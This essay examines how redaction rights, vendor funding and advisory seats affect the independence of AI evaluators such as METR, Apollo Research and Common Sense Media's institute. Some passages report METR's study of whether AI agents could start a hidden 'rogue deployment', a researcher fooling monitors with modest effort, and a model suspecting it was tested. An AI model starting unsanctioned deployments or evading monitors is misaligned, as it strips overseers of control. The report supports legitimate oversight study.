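Agreements often combine these arrangements, and a company's formal power to remove material does not reliably indicate how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review for METR and to redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. After hearing from Anthropic, METR changed some wording and improved part of its method but did not change any conclusions.

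Anthropic cut far more from the study of its research speed that METR published sixteen days later. According to METR, some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. The difference is probably due largely to the material. Jurkovic and her colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the later team had seen extensive internal data. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information from the study was also not limited to listed grounds, so Anthropic could remove nearly everything that made privileged access worthwhile.

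A vendor's veto over publication matters even if the vendor never uses it, because readers see only the reviews it chose not to block. If ten reviews were published without redactions, readers would still need to know whether the vendor had blocked any others before being reassured.

Evaluators can make a vendor's influence easier to see by publishing more than one version of a review. After METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 discussion of automated research, Anthropic planned to revise the public text. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated the revisions, with an appendix on the differences. It recommended the original because that version covered the report as METR had first received it. METR also promised a further review if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinions. Publishing both versions takes an evaluator little extra work and lets readers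 check whether criticism became milder after the vendor responded.

### Grounds for redaction

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic still intends to withhold dangerous information and commercial secrets, such as details of its computing power and training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the right to require that certain sensitive findings be redacted.

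Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information while leaving editorial control with the evaluator, so that nobody can remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether the redactions matter to its conclusions.

This rule is often easy to apply. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring system does not cover agents working in one internal database. The company has a good reason to remove the database's name, which an attacker could use, but not the conclusion that monitoring is incomplete. The evaluator could publish the conclusion, say that it has withheld the name, and explain how serious it considers the gap.

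Evaluators have reasons of their own to withhold information. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible but withhold three things: datasets with dangerous content, such as detailed questions and answers about weapons; methods for defeating a model's safeguards; and some test questions, because vendors may otherwise train later models on them. It also recommends that they describe anything they withhold well enough for readers to judge the results, for example by explaining how they built and checked a dataset.

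All three exceptions protect the public or the test. They do not include commercial secrecy, which causes the most difficulty. An evaluator can usually leave out the description of a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) without weakening the conclusion that it works, but commercial information is often the evidence itself. In METR's study of research speed, for example, the data that best showed how Anthropic was speeding up its work may have been what its rivals would like to copy.

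The rule about unfavourable findings helps little here, because the company has another genuine reason to redact and outsiders cannot see its motives. A right like METR's at Anthropic, to announce redactions and say which conclusions depend on them, does protect readers in such cases. With METR's estimate, readers at least knew that they could not check it.

There is some evidence that AI companies tolerate criticism in practice. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was published with its unfavourable verdict intact. Companies may find it easier to accept the publication of an unfavourable opinion than of the facts behind it, because readers can dismiss an opinion as one side of an argument, especially if the evaluator cannot show the evidence.

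### METR's pilot with four companies

The most ambitious attempt to separate a company's control over its own information from control over the report was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed the companies as a group and designed the exercise so that it could be repeated periodically, without waiting for each new model.

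METR first collected evidence for the period from February 16 to March 16. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also supplied non-public information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR also used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR learned of some companies' incidents only through private reports.

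METR then wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public facts METR could use publicly, and it could ask METR to remove or anonymize a fact. Until a company approved the first of these facts for public use, it could leave the pilot for any reason without the public learning that it had taken part (a silent exit).

After the companies had approved the facts, METR wrote the public report itself. The companies had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date, explicitly for notice only. It made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments, then published the report on May 19.

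METR regarded this as a clear improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit some reports for approval. The companies still controlled which internal facts appeared, but METR could reach its own conclusions, including uncomfortable ones. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not one that could survive a serious effort to shut it down. It also disclosed that its researcher at Anthropic had disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they might with an AI model's reasoning.

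The report includes a redaction statement in which METR says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The statement is useful, but METR decided what counted as important and acknowledged that this was subjective. Companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not mark those removals in the text. Readers therefore cannot assume that METR published all its evidence for a claim just because there is no note beside it.

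METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it wrote that this also affected the design of the pilot and its judgement along the way. It challenged redactions only when it considered them fairly serious. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not especially relevant to its assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

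METR stood by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim that is both weak and marginal does little harm. But wanting to stay on good terms can also affect which claims an evaluator considers weak or marginal. The harm from avoiding comparisons was more definite. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality, but the report's design made it harder for employees, investors and regulators to find out whose was worst.

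One reader, replying to METR's announcement, wrote that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That may be too strong, because companies want credible outsiders to vouch for them and METR has few competitors. But a company can still sell its products if it stops working with METR, while METR cannot test internal models without a company's consent.

### Leaving without a trace

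When vendors can withdraw from an assessment without public notice, the results can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose ten vendors join and five have serious weaknesses. Three of those five leave after reading their private reports, so the public report covers seven vendors, two of which are weak. Even if everything in the report is accurate, readers would conclude that less than a third of vendors have serious weaknesses, when the true share is half.

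The report names four companies that stayed in METR's pilot, but the public can't tell from it whether a fifth joined and left, because the term is meant to conceal withdrawals.

The option to leave also gives a company bargaining power, even if the company never leaves. While the company is deciding which facts to approve, the evaluator knows that it could lose everything it has learned there by disputing one redaction. This gives the evaluator a strong reason to give way on details, although METR attributed its own reluctance to fight over redactions to its working relationships in general, not to any particular threat.

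METR offered the term because it wanted the companies to take part. The exercise had no template, and METR was asking companies to expose their most capable internal models and unflattering facts about how they supervised those models. The companies could not know what kind of report would result, so their lawyers would find it much easier to agree if the companies could change their minds. Without the option, some of the four might have refused, and the public would have learned nothing about them from the exercise.

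This argument is good for a pilot but weaker for later rounds, because companies can now read the first report and see how METR treats their information. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and wrote that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

An evaluator could announce the participants at the start. A company could still withdraw, but it would have to explain why. Some companies might then decline to join, although readers would learn more from a public refusal than from a hidden withdrawal. Alternatively, the evaluator could publish only the number of companies that left, but there are so few companies at the frontier that people would probably guess the names.

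### The dispute over embedded evaluators' findings

By September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators the freedom to decide what they publish. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the promise first, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" within days. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported that outside experts responded with a letter, backed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, setting conditions for embedded evaluation.

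Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), however, cited two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They said the companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from being embedded at two companies at once.

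It is reasonable for companies to fear that evaluators will leak their secrets. A ban on working at two companies at once would reduce that risk without restricting what the report says, though it would be a serious constraint in a field with so few evaluators. Giving companies control over the text is a broader remedy, but it only prevents an evaluator from publishing a secret, not from repeating it in private. Reuters also quoted a person with knowledge of past dealings who said that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

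The companies' positions seem to have moved quickly. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, cites Reuters as reporting that both companies still wanted strict control on October 5, but that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own conclusions and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

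Published documents partly support both replies. METR had worked with Anthropic for months, yet Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed on October 20 that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. The agreement predated Anthropic's new policy, and METR expected different terms in future. Anthropic's reply may have described its usual behaviour correctly without mentioning that it could veto the review.

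OpenAI's reply seems to conflict with its statement eleven months earlier that it reviewed and approved evaluators' publications. The supplier terms require approval for any publication, not only for the confidential parts. OpenAI may have changed its policy for embedded evaluators, or it may distinguish between approving a report and approving the facts in it.

The August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that an AI company can influence a report without deleting anything. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) notes that the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after OpenAI commented on it. They were free to reject the comments, and a company under investigation will often spot real mistakes. But emphasis affects what journalists and legislators remember, and a redaction statement does not show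 how the emphasis changed. Evaluators could address this by publishing the company's comments with their own replies.

Anthropic's approval requirement for new evaluators has some justification, because newcomers are more likely to misread a result or accidentally reveal a secret. But it applies to the evaluators least able to object, since a newcomer that wants to be invited back can't threaten to walk away as credibly as an established evaluator can. A fixed end to the trial period would help, as would a rule that the vendor may correct errors and remove listed secrets but not block the report.

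Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic would have no veto over METR's conclusions. This was a substantial concession, but Anthropic kept the power to redact, which it then used on METR's study of the company's research speed.

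Kalkar and colleagues see the dispute as a sign that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of embedded evaluations. They propose an arbitration authority for disputes over access, which would decide what a company must share based on what evaluators need rather than what the company prefers. The same body could rule on redactions by reading the disputed passage in private and deciding whether it contains a genuine secret and whether the evaluator could make its point without revealing it. Until such a body exists, an evaluator who thinks a redaction is unjustified can either accept it and, if the contract allows, tell readers what it affects, or refuse to publish.

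## How vendor money reaches evaluators and what it does to findings

An evaluator can risk a dispute with a vendor over a redaction only if it could survive without that vendor's support. Vendors pay evaluators fees, give them free use of models, make grants and contribute to industry funds. Some evaluators that refuse vendor money have donors who have invested in AI companies. How much pressure each kind of support creates depends on who sets the amount, who can stop it and what the vendor may ask for in return.

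### Fees and free credits

OpenAI offers to pay every outside organisation that assesses its models, because it wants a stable and well-funded supply of assessors. According to OpenAI, the compensation may be money or API credits, which cover the cost of running its models, and it never depends on the results. OpenAI chooses which assessors to work with and whether to work with them again. In return, it asks them for confidentiality and, under its published supplier terms, the right to approve their publications.

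OpenAI's promise not to pay by result prevents it from rewarding a favourable report directly, but it could still hire a different evaluator next time. An evaluator that writes a harsh report would receive its full fee and might then lose the next contract.

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluation should grow into an established industry in which evaluators earn a fair wage. Until better funding mechanisms exist, it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. It also refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This last rule is sensible because outsiders can compare a fee with the going rate for similar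 work, but a vendor could make a grant as large as it liked.

METR says its current policy is to accept no funding from AI companies and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations and individuals, with some from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract to advise the European AI Office. METR says that independent funding has let it pursue the research it considers most promising and helps keep that research accurate. Even without company money, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Other evaluators might struggle to do the same, since METR is unusually well known and many of them would be asking the same donors.

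METR refuses fees from AI companies but accepts "significant free tokens", which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. OpenAI counts such credits as compensation, while METR doesn't count them as funding. METR used about $400,000 worth of credits to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, which is less than 1% of the $71 million, so it could probably have paid for them. But the vendor also sets the rate limits and decides who may use an unreleased model, and METR can't buy either elsewhere. Refusing fees therefore protects METR from losing income over a harsh report, but the vendor could still withdraw its access.

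Refusing fees does not remove personal ties either. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it does not make it easier for evaluators to criticise their friends.

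### The AI Safety Fund

When a vendor contributes to a fund, whoever runs the fund chooses the recipients. The main industry example is the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 and has raised more than $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from the Forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic donors including the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund supports independent safety research, including work on standardised outside evaluations.

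At first the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, administered the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. This weakened the arrangement, because a researcher whose work might embarrass a member company must now ask that company's industry body for a grant. The fund is still an improvement on a direct fee, since no single vendor chooses the recipients, but the member companies share some interests. For example, they might all prefer research on measuring dangerous capabilities to research on whether companies keep their safety promises.

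The donors decide how much to give and whether to give again. Once they have paid, a grant recipient's funding is more secure than a contractor's, because an annoyed company can't easily withdraw its share. The fund has distributed two rounds of grants, and the Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research.

The fund is also small, at $10 million. METR alone raised about seven times as much in six months, and Anthropic expects to spend at least a hundred times as much on a single partnership.

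### Anthropic and Accenture

That partnership is with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026), Anthropic said that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the testing of Anthropic's models and safeguards and the assessment of the models' alignment. Anthropic said it chose Accenture because the firm helps businesses and governments deploy AI and understands how they use it. A large firm can also hire quickly, which matters when qualified evaluators are scarce.

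Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the companies as "committing" the money. Anthropic itself uses the word "expect", which leaves both companies more room to spend less or stop early.

Anthropic will pay for the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither yet exists. Companies rarely criticise their own arrangements so openly, but one with $1 billion to spend could probably have helped to start a pooled fund.

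Accenture also does a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, and tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would get Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture is now the largest user of Claude Code, according to Stanciuc. A damaging report on Claude could cost Accenture its evaluation fees and hurt a product it recommends to clients. Government funding would remove the worry about fees, but Accenture would still have Claude-based services to sell.

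Accenture also has reasons to want faults found early. Its clients would blame it if Claude failed them, and it has a reputation to protect in many other lines of business. But these reasons apply mostly to faults that clients would notice, and a client is unlikely to notice that an unreleased model inside Anthropic has evaded its monitors.

Accenture as a whole easily meets Anthropic's standard of financial independence. Its revenue in financial year 2025 was about $70 billion. If Anthropic spread $1 billion evenly over five years and paid all of it to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of that revenue.

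The sum is much larger relative to Faculty's size than to Accenture's. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) reported that Faculty had more than 400 AI specialists when Accenture announced plans to buy it in January. On the same assumptions, $200 million a year would come to nearly $500,000 for each of them. The unit that writes the reports could depend heavily on Anthropic even though Accenture doesn't. Faculty had also worked on safety for both Anthropic and OpenAI before the purchase, so Anthropic was hiring an existing supplier.

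Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings. Accenture's terms therefore depend on what it negotiates with Anthropic. Anthropic's policy is to review and approve reports from new evaluators, which would presumably include Accenture.

### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Vendors can also give money to an organisation that rates their products for the public. On May 5, 2026, Common Sense Media launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to set safety standards for AI products that children use, test the products against those standards and publish the results. Common Sense Media (2026) compared the plan to independent crash tests for cars, which show buyers what is safe and push manufacturers to improve. The institute also plans to build open-source tests that developers can run on their own models.

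*Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the institute has a budget of $20 million a year. Its industry-related funders are Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit side of OpenAI) and Pinterest. Its philanthropic funders at launch included several wealthy investors and the Walton Family Foundation. The Bezos Family Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation have since joined.

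Common Sense Media says on the institute's website that some of the institute's funders make AI products that the institute tests. It also says that the institute alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and has complete editorial independence over what it publishes. Most embedded evaluators have not obtained a promise this strong. The institute can make it partly because it can test publicly available products, so vendors have no confidential information to protect.

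John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, wished the institute luck and accepted that somebody had to pay the bills, but was "skeptical about the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors" (Gruber, 2026). He was replying to Geoffrey Fowler, a former *Washington Post* technology columnist and the institute's first new employee. Fowler had written that the funders had no say over what the institute published, and that Jeff Bezos's ownership of the *Post* had not softened his own criticism of Amazon.

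Fowler's experience shows that a journalist can criticise the owner's other company and keep the job, but a columnist doesn't set the newspaper's budget. At the institute, the managers who have to raise $20 million every year are the most exposed to a funder's displeasure, and they also influence which products the institute tests first and how strict its standards are.

Hendrix put the same concern to Bruce Reed, who heads Common Sense Media's AI work, and noted that government safety institutes depend less on corporate money. Reed replied that Common Sense Media had spent 20 years earning its independence and that the companies it rates shout at it all the time. He said that the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what gets published, and that funding comes from both philanthropy and industry. Reed said he would be happy for government to do the job, but thought the current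 administration was not inclined to.

The parent organisation's record partly supports Reed. Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk", although companies or foundations connected with both products now fund the institute. It also rated Google's Gemini product for schools "high risk" and xAI's Grok an "unacceptable risk". Neither Google nor xAI is among the institute's listed funders. These few ratings don't suggest that funders received special treatment, and the OpenAI Foundation funded the institute despite the "high risk" rating.

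But Common Sense Media had published critical assessments of these chatbots before the institute launched, so those assessments can't show how a rater behaves once it has vendors' money to lose. The institute's ratings of new versions of ChatGPT and Claude will be a better test. A milder rating might still mean that the product had become safer. Outsiders could tell whether the product had improved or the rater had become more lenient only if the institute published its methods and kept them consistent enough to compare ratings from year to year.

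Common Sense Media also has a political relationship with OpenAI. In early 2026, the two backed rival California ballot initiatives on children's use of AI. On January 9, four months before the institute's launch, they announced that they had merged the initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) wrote the joint measure, which would require age checks and parental controls, ban advertising aimed at children and let the state attorney general seek penalties. It would also require independent audits of AI systems for risks to children.

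OpenAI's support helped Common Sense Media avoid an expensive contest between two similar-sounding proposals, and the measure would place real duties on OpenAI. The support also made Common Sense Media a political ally of a company whose product it rates. A harsh report on ChatGPT during a joint campaign would be awkward for both. The audit requirement could also create demand for the kind of testing the institute does, although the announcement doesn't give it any role in the audits.

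Reed told Hendrix that the institute will leave advocacy to Common Sense Media. The separation is limited because the institute operates under Common Sense Media and Reed spoke for both. It would be more convincing if Common Sense Media promised not to campaign jointly with companies whose products the institute was rating.

### Donors with money in AI companies

An evaluator that takes no money from vendors may still receive it from their investors. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. Tallinn has since contributed to the AI Safety Fund and is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought donations to METR. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that Schmidt founded with his wife, Wendy, supports METR and the AI Safety Fund. Moskovitz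 and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Coefficient Giving gave $22,732,096 in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks.

With these donations, the donor sets the amount and can stop giving, and the vendor has no contract through which to ask for anything. The concern is that donors who still hold shares in the vendor would lose money if an evaluator's findings seriously damaged the company. METR's ban on donations from frontier company employees, as stated on its website, does not cover outside investors.

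Funding from a foundation whose donors hold AI shares creates a weaker conflict of interest than a vendor's fee. A foundation usually has its own staff and many other grants, and a donor who mainly wanted to protect an investment would have little reason to pay for hostile scrutiny of it. The more practical risk is that a crash in AI shares could reduce the income of many evaluators at once, including those that had avoided vendors' money. Vendors might then be the only funders with money to offer.

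### Why the share matters more than the sum

A small payment can make one evaluator dependent on a vendor, even when a much larger payment leaves another independent. In the following hypothetical figures, each evaluator receives money from one vendor and is about to publish a report that the vendor dislikes.

| Hypothetical evaluator | Yearly budget | From the vendor | Share of budget | Savings | Time needed to replace the money |
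|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large institute | $50 million | $5 million | 10% | $10 million | 12 months |
| Small nonprofit | $1 million | $600,000 | 60% | $200,000 | 12 months |
| Small nonprofit with a backup donor | $1 million | $600,000 | 60% | $200,000 | 1 month |

If the vendor stops paying, the large institute loses $5 million over the year it takes to find another funder. It can cover that loss with half its savings, so it can publish without cutting staff.

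The small nonprofit loses $50,000 a month. Its savings run out after four months, and it then has to operate for eight more on 40% of its budget. It would probably have to dismiss more than half its staff. The vendor has far more power over the nonprofit than over the large institute, even though it gives the nonprofit less than an eighth as much money.

The nonprofit with a backup donor receives the same sum from the vendor, and the same share of its funding. But the donor has promised to replace any lost vendor money within a month, so publishing costs the nonprofit only $50,000. It is therefore almost as free to publish as the large institute.

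The same arithmetic applies to the Youth AI Safety Institute. Suppose its three industry-related funders together gave $2 million of the $20 million. The institute could lose them all and carry on with modest cuts. If they instead gave $12 million, losing them would threaten most of its work. Reed's "diverse mix" could describe either case, and Common Sense Media names the funders without saying how much each one gives.

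Having three such funders instead of one also offers less protection than it seems to. A strict new standard for chatbots could displease both Anthropic and OpenAI, and both might withdraw their funding.

Evaluators can give the public much better information about their funding, as Epoch AI does by listing the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more. Anyone who knows Epoch AI's budget can then estimate how much it depends on a particular donor. Publishing such a list costs almost nothing. Evaluators could also disclose the value of free credits, which donor lists rarely include, and say how long they could operate without their largest funder.

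### Industry-sponsored drug studies

Evaluators usually insist that money does not affect their findings, and most of them probably believe it. Medical researchers have had decades to test similar assurances in their own field. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) brought the evidence together. Cochrane is an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research.

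The reviewers searched for papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded by other sources. They found 75, many of which covered a large number of studies, and combined the results where the papers measured the same thing.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable findings on whether a treatment worked (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would do so. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (interval 1.19 to 1.51).

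Sponsored studies were also less likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results (ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Some of the difference therefore arose from how the researchers described their findings.

The evidence on harms was much weaker. The ratio for favourable findings on side effects was 1.37, but it came from only four papers and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might have been considerably more reassuring about side effects than other studies, or less reassuring.

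The review can't prove that money caused the differences, because sponsors weren't assigned to studies at random. Companies may, for example, choose to test drugs that already look promising. But poor technique doesn't explain the gap, since sponsored studies were about as rigorous as the others on most of the standard measures and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the usual checks for bias miss something about industry sponsorship. For instance, a company can compare its drug with a weak rival, or with too low a dose of a good one, in an otherwise well-run study.

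### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how this arrangement, known as the issuer-pays model, failed. If one agency refused to give a security the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to another. Agencies that wanted repeat business therefore had a reason to be lenient, and they gave top ratings to securities that contained risky mortgages. Investors relied on these ratings and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

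The agencies also used models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An agency that charged investors might have made the same mistake, so the collapse alone doesn't show how much of the error came from who paid.

Cleaner evidence comes from 1974, when Standard & Poor's stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and began charging issuers, as its rival Moody's already did. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the change. Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while it charged investors, and rose to match them after the switch. The increase was concentrated in bonds with larger expected fees or lower quality, where the agency had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer. A general improvement in bond quality is an unlikely explanation,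 because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

### What applies to AI evaluation

AI companies choose their evaluators and often pay them, as banks did with rating agencies, and can hire a different evaluator next time. Evaluators make many judgements, such as how hard to push a model, how many attempts to allow it and whether to call a worrying result an anomaly. These judgements could drift in the vendor's favour without anyone lying. For example, an evaluator that chose a small token budget could report its measurements correctly and still make the model look less dangerous.

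The drug evidence also suggests that an evaluator's conclusions may be more flattering than its results, so readers should check for bias by comparing the summary with the data. Heavy redaction makes this impossible, which is why payment combined with control over publication is more worrying than either alone.

Other features of these industries apply less well to AI evaluation. Manufacturers designed and ran many sponsored drug trials themselves, which makes those trials more like a vendor's internal tests than an outside evaluation. The Cochrane ratios therefore don't measure how much a fee distorts the work of an organisation such as Apollo Research. Rating agencies sold grades that many investors needed before they could buy a bond, so a bad grade could prevent a sale. Few AI customers yet require an evaluator's approval, so vendors have less reason to look for a lenient evaluator. That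 would change if governments or insurers began to require a favourable report.

Nobody appears to have measured the effect of payment on AI evaluations. Apollo Research, which normally charges for its work, published the finding that GPT-5.5 often suspected it was being tested. METR, which refuses payment, admitted that its wish to stay on good terms with companies had affected how it negotiated redactions. These cases suggest that paid evaluators can still publish awkward findings and that refusing payment doesn't remove all pressure to please companies, but there are far too few of them to calculate a ratio like Cochrane's.

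A proper comparison would give paid and unpaid evaluators the same model, access and question, then have reviewers grade the reports without knowing which evaluators were paid. It would be expensive, and vendors would have to agree to it. A cheaper study could compare existing reports by source of funding, as the papers in the Cochrane review did. But METR, which refuses vendors' money, also has some of the deepest access, so a simple comparison could not separate the effect of payment from the effect of access. The researchers would also need a list of every evaluation that vendors had commissioned, including unpublished ones. Many drug trials must be entered in a public register before they begin, which makes missing results easier to spot, but AI evaluation has no equivalent.

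## Seats on advisory boards

Some AI companies let their employees sit on the advisory boards of organisations that evaluate those companies, and some recruit outside experts to advisory boards of their own. The advice of both kinds of board is usually non-binding. A seat can still be valuable because advisers often see plans and results before the public does and can influence decisions long before they are formally made.

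### What a seat can carry

A vote is the clearest power a board seat can give. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), a panel of volunteer experts gave companies letter grades covering 42 indicators of responsible conduct. The institute recruited mainly from academia rather than industry to reduce conflicts of interest, which was sensible because the panel's grades went into the rating.

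Most advisers have no vote. Apollo Research, for example, describes its advisers as experts who give feedback on its research and overall strategy. Such an adviser may see a draft method and suggest changes, and small changes can greatly affect the results. Suppose a rater scores two companies out of 100 on their published safety commitments and on evidence that they keep them. Company A scores 80 for commitments and 30 for evidence, and company B scores 50 for both. A leads by 65 to 50 if commitments count for 70% of the total, but B leads by 50 to 45 if they count for 30%. An adviser who persuaded the rater to make that change in weights would reverse the ranking with the same scores.

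Advisers can also influence which subjects an organisation studies. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. The board guides the programme's direction and research focus. In answer to a House of Lords question, the government said that the board has no role in choosing grants, but it did not answer the part about members' declarations and recusals. One board member, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received a grant of up to £697,756 for a project he leads. Keeping advisers out of grant selection is a safeguard, but a board that helped set the programme's priorities could still have made some applications more likely to succeed. Kahl stresses that this is a question for the institution and makes no allegation against Bengio.

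Early notice of results is useful to a company. If an employee on the advisory board hears in May that a report due in June will criticise the company's chatbot, the company can fix the fault sooner. It can also use the month to prepare a rebuttal or press the evaluator to soften its wording.

Finally, when an evaluator lists an engineer from a leading AI company among its advisers, the evaluator looks better informed and the company looks more open to scrutiny.

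### The terms that decide how much a seat is worth

A board's charter, which sets out its powers and rules, determines which of these things its members get. The table compares terms that leave a board dependent on the organisation it advises with terms that give it some independence.

| Charter term | Dependent board | More independent board |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The organisation picks members and can drop them without explanation | Members serve fixed terms, and the organisation gives public reasons for removing anyone |
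| Confidentiality | Members cannot discuss anything they learn | Members protect trade secrets but can disclose the advice they gave |
| Recusal | Members decide for themselves when to step aside | Someone else reads their declarations of interests and decides |
| Publication of advice | The organisation decides what to publish | The board publishes its own advice, including dissent |
| Budget | Members rely on the organisation's staff for information | The board can hire staff and commission research |
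| Duty to answer | The organisation can ignore advice | The organisation replies in writing by a deadline and gives reasons |

When a vendor's employee advises an evaluator, the main confidentiality risk is that the adviser will tell the vendor about an unfinished test. A promise of secrecy helps, but an engineer who has read the test can't forget it when working on the model.

Recusal only partly removes the conflict of interest when an AI company's employee sits on an evaluator's advisory board. The employee can leave the room when the evaluator discusses the employer's score, but discussions of the rating method, such as its weights or pass marks, affect every company's score, including the employer's. To remove the conflict, the employee would have to stay out of all decisions about the method as well.

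### An Anthropic adviser at SaferAI

SaferAI is a French nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage risk. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI used 65 criteria in its July 2025 ratings and found weak practices throughout the industry, including at Anthropic. SaferAI also says on its recruitment page that it works in the European committee that writes technical specifications for the EU AI Act.

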